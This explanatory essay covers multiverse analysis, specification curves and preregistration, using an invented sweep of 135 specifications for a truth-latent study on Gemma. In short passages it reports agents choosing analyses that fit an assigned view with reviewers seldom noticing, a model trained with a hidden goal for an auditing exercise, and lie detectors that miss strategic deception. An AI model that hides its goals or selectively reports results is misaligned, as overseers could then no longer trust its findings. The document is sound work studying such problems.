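Steegen et al. (2016) introduced the method in *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis*, using data from a 2013 study of 275 women. The study had reported that when women were most fertile, those who were single were less religious and those in relationships were more religious (p = .012).

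1. **List the choices and the reasonable options for each.** Steegen et al. found five, and took most of the options from other papers by the same research group. There were five ways to define the fertile days, two ways to estimate the next period, three ways to define being single, three rules for excluding women by cycle length, and two rules for excluding women who were unsure of their dates. Together they make 180 combinations.
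2. **Remove combinations that contradict themselves.** Some used a woman's reported cycle length to exclude her but her calculated length to estimate her next period, or the reverse. Removing these left 120.
3. **Run the same test on every remaining combination.** Only 7 of the 120 gave p < .05.
4. **Find out which choices change the result.** In a second, larger sample, 88 of 210 combinations gave a significant effect on religiosity. Much of the variation came from how the researchers classified women who said they were "dating or involved with only one partner".

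The last step can also improve the next study. Steegen et al. point out that a clearer questionnaire answer would settle who counts as single and cut the 120 combinations to 40, which they call "deflating" the multiverse. An interpretability researcher can do the same by finding a good reason to prefer one option. For example, if a claim is about what the model has computed by the end of a sentence, she can drop pooling rules that include earlier tokens.

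A multiverse analysis can also support a result. One example in *Making Uncertainty Visible* (Linde, Sun and colleagues, 2026) revisits an earlier study, which found that news outlets write more about China in countries that trade more with it. Linde and colleagues varied six decisions, which made 144 combinations. The estimated effect was positive in all of them, though the interval around it included zero in some.

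Steegen et al. varied only how researchers prepare the data. Later researchers also vary the statistical model. *Multicurious* (Short et al., 2026) is a practical guide to multiverse analysis.

Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson introduced the *specification curve* in 2020 as a way to display and test the results. Researchers choose specifications that are justified, valid and not redundant, plot the results, and then test all the specifications together. The upper panel of the plot shows every estimate, sorted from smallest to largest. The lower panel has a row for each option, with a mark under every estimate that used it. If an option's marks cluster at one end, the option is associated with low or high estimates. If they are spread evenly, it probably makes little difference.

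The best-known example from Simonsohn and his co-authors concerns a claim that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people. Linde, Sun and Chan (2026) explain in *IPMAN* that the result depended on choices such as whether to remove outliers. The analysis had 1,728 specifications, too many to read in one plot, so Simonsohn and his co-authors plotted only 250, taking 50 from the extremes and 200 at random. Linde, Sun and Chan instead recommend a decision tree that keeps only the choices with the largest influence.

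### What would a sweep of 135 specifications show?

Suppose the researcher in the Gemma study sweeps five layers (9, 13, 17, 22 and 29), three pooling rules (full stop, mean and maximum), three widths (16,000, 64,000 and 256,000) and three values of L0 (10, 50 and 150). That makes

$$5 \times 3 \times 3 \times 3 = 135$$

specifications. They need 45 dictionaries, because the pooling rule doesn't affect the dictionary. Google's set covers four of these layers, so she has to train nine dictionaries for layer 13. She runs the model once on each statement and stores the activations at all five layers.

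She claims that Gemma has a latent that separates true statements from false ones. In each specification, she picks the latent with the highest AUROC on the validation statements and measures its AUROC on the test statements. She decides in advance that a test AUROC of at least 0.80 supports the claim. The results in the table are invented. Each cell covers nine specifications, one for each combination of width and L0, and gives the number that reach 0.80.

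| Layer | Full stop | Mean | Maximum | Total out of 27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 13 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| 17 | 9 | 4 | 3 | 16 |
| 22 | 9 | 5 | 3 | 17 |
| 29 | 8 | 2 | 1 | 11 |

Only 48 of the 135 specifications (36%) support the claim. But at the full stop, 26 of the 27 specifications from layer 17 onwards support it, so width and L0 hardly matter there. Reporting only the overall figure would make the result look fragile. In a specification curve, the marks for layer 9 would cluster at the low end and those for the full stop would be mostly at the high end.

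The specifications that have to agree depend on the claim:

| Claim | Results needed |
|---|---|
| The model has a truth latent at some layer | at least one success, confirmed on new statements |
| Layer 17 has a truth latent | success at most widths and L0 values at layer 17 |
| Truth emerges at layer 17 | success from layer 17 onwards, and failure at 9 and 13 |
| The layer doesn't matter | similar results at all five layers |

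These results support the researcher's claim about layer 17 at the full stop, but her claim about emergence is weaker. If the four successes at layer 13 all have an L0 of 150, she would conclude that the latent first appears at layer 13 or at layer 17 depending on the sparsity.

The failures with mean pooling don't necessarily count against her either. Most tokens in a statement come before it is clear whether the statement is true, so averaging over them tests something slightly different. When a choice changes what she is testing, she should report each option's results separately instead of combining them into one percentage.

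If she narrows the claim to "from layer 17 onwards, at the full stop" after seeing the table, she is selecting from 135 results, so she should confirm it on statements that she hasn't used in the sweep. She should also count successes at cut-offs of 0.75 and 0.85, in case many results sit just above or below 0.80. She picks a latent separately for each specification, so a high AUROC in all of them doesn't mean that the latents are the same. Within a layer, she can check this by comparing their decoder directions.

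To test all the specifications together, she can shuffle the true and false labels, repeat the whole sweep, and count how many specifications succeed. If she does this several hundred times and almost never gets 48 or more successes, chance is an unlikely explanation for the original 48. She has to apply each shuffle to all 135 specifications, because they use the same statements and tend to succeed or fail together. Treating them as 135 independent experiments would greatly exaggerate the evidence.

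### What if there isn't enough computing power?

A study can run a random sample of the specifications. If the true share of successes is 36%, a random 40 of the 135 would usually give an estimate within about 12 percentage points of that share. This would be enough to show that the result isn't universal, but not to explain why.

Random sampling saves little compute if most of it goes to training dictionaries, because forty random specifications would need about 29 of the 45 dictionaries. It is better to train 15 dictionaries, three per layer, and apply all three pooling rules to each, for 45 specifications. The researcher can choose the 15 so that every layer appears with every width and every L0, and every width appears with every L0. She could still miss a problem that arises only at one layer with one particular width and L0.

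Linde and colleagues, writing about computational social science, suggest a "mini-multiverse" that includes only the combinations of choices that matter most. Selecting these combinations is another analytic choice, so they recommend recording the selection in advance. They also want researchers to report runs that crash or fail to converge, since published papers usually omit them. Mahale reported the scoring objective that crashed.

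In the Gemma study, the existing evidence suggests that the researcher could reasonably drop layer 9 if she cares only about the second half of the model. But she should not sweep one choice at a time with the others fixed. If she had swept the layers only at an L0 of 50, she would have missed the successes at layer 13.

### What does preregistration add?

Preregistering a sweep can protect it from selective reporting, though preregistering only one analysis doesn't show whether the others would agree. *Crowdsourcing Multiverse Analyses*, a 2025 tutorial, warns that researchers can still add or omit specifications in a sweep to get the result they want, and suggests asking other researchers for the options. Preregistration is a simpler safeguard because it fixes the grid and the rule for success. If the researcher preregisters the 135 specifications and the cut-off of 0.80, she can't quietly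 remove layer 9 afterwards to raise the success rate from 36% to 44%.

Mahale shows how this can work in interpretability. Mahale put the plan in a public code repository before the main sweep and recorded every departure from it in a separate file, with the date and whether the affected result had already been seen. Before testing the second rule for choosing shared tokens, Noël did something similar and wrote down which result would mean that the correction had failed.

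A plan can also commit a researcher to a poor test. Mahale preregistered a comparison of how often circuits led to different statements with how often they got different prompts right. The gap was 33 percentage points, well above the planned threshold of 10. When Mahale compared circuits of the same size, the gap fell below the threshold at six of the ten sizes. Mahale reported both the planned result and the breakdown by size that undermines it.

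Bell and Kampman acknowledge that machine learning researchers often can't predict which settings will work. They suggest preregistering the range of settings to search or the method for choosing among them. Alternatively, a researcher can explore freely and then run a separate confirmatory study, as long as she labels the two clearly.

### Does a majority of specifications show that a claim is true?

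The share of successful specifications depends on which options the researcher includes. Suppose she adds two pooling rules to the 135-specification sweep. If both behave just like the full stop, the share rises from 36% to 47%. If both behave like the maximum, it falls to 28%, even though the model is the same in both cases.

Linde, Sun and Chan warn against reading a plot of many estimates as a probability distribution, a mistake they call the "illusion of probability", after earlier work on visualisation. The most common estimate is no more likely to be correct than the others. All 135 specifications could also share a flaw. If the true statements happened to mention more famous cities than the false ones, every specification might find a latent for fame rather than truth.

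Unjustified specifications can also make a good result look weak. Linde, Sun and Chan describe a dispute over a political science study with 3.6 billion specifications that seemed to show that findings in the field were not robust. Auspurg objected that many of the specifications violated the assumptions of the statistical methods, and found that the estimates were more stable without most of the unjustified ones.

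A researcher should leave out options that are plainly wrong, such as trying to zero an attention head by blanking part of the layer's output after the heads have been mixed. But Steegen et al. recommend including every plausible option, not just those the researcher considers best. Readers who think one option is better can then look at its results alone, but only if the researcher publishes the result of every specification and not just a percentage.

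These objections don't refute Mahale's filing rule, which measures whether analysts would agree, not whether they would be right. Its weakness is that the company defines the set of specifications. In the invented sweep, the claim's share is 36% over all 135 specifications, which fails the rule. If the company declares only the full stop and layers 17 to 29, the share rises to 96%, which passes even at a tolerance of 5%. Either set may be reasonable, so a regulator would have to examine the company's reasons for excluding the rest.

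### Should every project follow these rules?

In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) write that it was good for the field to begin without fixed standards, because nobody knew which practices worked. They now want shared guidelines, partly because two peer-reviewed papers gave conflicting explanations of the same behaviour. A third paper found that both were partly right, and that differences in method had made them impossible to compare.

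They propose a public platform where researchers can post replications, failed experiments and criticisms at any time, and where the community gradually turns useful practices into guidelines. They also want a system that tracks which evidence and assumptions each claim depends on. If a later study showed that a dictionary was too sparse, for example, anyone could find the claims that relied on that dictionary.

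Lan and colleagues warn that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigour, so they want guidelines to aid judgement, not to serve as a definitive test. Lin and Liu similarly warn that authors could fill sections on assumptions with standard phrases. The reporting list has the same weakness. "We chose layer 17 on validation data" satisfies it even if the validation data were too easy to reveal differences between layers, as happened with two of the lie detectors that von Klinski and colleagues tested.

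It makes sense to require less of exploratory work. A researcher can easily record which layers and latents she tried, and she can save the full sweep for the claims she wants to put in an abstract.

Some researchers would instead settle these choices by testing which option works best for a practical purpose. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, recommends choosing a *proxy task*, a measurable task that stands in for the real goal. It also advises starting with simple methods and giving open-ended exploration a time limit, such as two weeks, before looking for a task to check the findings.

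The team came to this view through working on SAEs for much of 2024. They measured progress by the trade-off between reconstruction error and sparsity, but found it hard to say what a lower error meant. They learned more from practical tests. For example, they had expected classifiers built on a few SAE latents to cope better with unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false.

A practical test is a good way to choose settings for a detector. If the Gemma researcher only wants to flag false statements, she can pick the layer and pooling rule that work best on realistic held-out data, even if other layers fail. The choice of task then matters because, as the team warns, a method can do well on the task without serving the real goal. A lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now", could do very well on a benchmark and still miss strategic deception.

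The approach is less useful for claims about how a model works. Two dictionaries can support equally good classifiers while dividing the concept of truth differently, so performance can't show which division reflects the model. The DeepMind team replies that researchers can test understanding too, by making a prediction that could prove false. In one study they cite, researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal, and other researchers who didn't know the goal tried to find it. Researchers could similarly test a claim about Gemma's truth latent by using it to predict how ablating the latent would change the model's answers on new statements.

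### Can AI agents run the sweep?

AI agents make it much easier to try many analyses, which helps both people who want to hide their choices and people who want to reveal them. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave agents data on four disputed questions, such as whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state. They gave each agent a short description of a researcher who held one of two opposing views and told it to analyse the data rigorously. The agent then fitted 100 models in ten rounds and chose one to report.

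The agents' conclusions tended to match the views they had been given. On immigration, the gap between the two groups of agents was 72% as large as the gap between human researchers who had studied the same data. A gap remained even after Miao and colleagues shuffled the data to remove any real link between immigration and attitudes.

Reviewers rarely noticed a problem. A separate AI reviewer found no major error in 86% of the 160 reports. Human experts examined 40 of them, and for 78% of those, at least two of the three experts found no major error. The logs, however, showed that the two groups began with nearly identical results and diverged as they tried different models. Most agents then chose a final model that suited their assigned view. In an interpretability study, such a log would automatically fill in the "options tried" column of the reporting list.

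Miao and colleagues also used the logs to build a specification curve for the immigration question, with 4,392 specifications that had passed review. They compare a reported result with this set by means of an *m-value*, which is the probability that a specification drawn from the set gives a result at least as extreme:

$$m = 2\,\min\big\{\Pr(T \le t),\ \Pr(T \ge t)\big\}$$

Here $t$ is the reported result and $T$ is the result of a randomly drawn specification. If 3 of the 135 Gemma specifications had an AUROC at least as high as the reported one, $m$ would be $2 \times 3/135 = 0.044$. Among the human analyses of immigration, 13.5% had an m-value below 0.05, compared with the 5% expected if researchers had picked specifications at random.

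A low m-value means that a result is unusual among the alternatives, and readers should look for the reason. It doesn't show that the result is wrong. Probes work better at some layers than at others, so a researcher who properly chooses the best layer on validation data could get a low m-value every time.

The set of specifications for the immigration question cost about $100 to build. Its contents depend on the agents, the views assigned to them and the prompts, although a second set built with another company's model put the human results in nearly the same order (a rank correlation of 0.93). About 80% of the human analyses used methods that the agents had also tried. *ForkSCOPE*, which maps agents' choices in a single case study, also leaves open whether agents cover the choices that human experts would consider. Neither study tested agents on interpretability, where an agent might sweep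 every layer but never consider reading different tokens.
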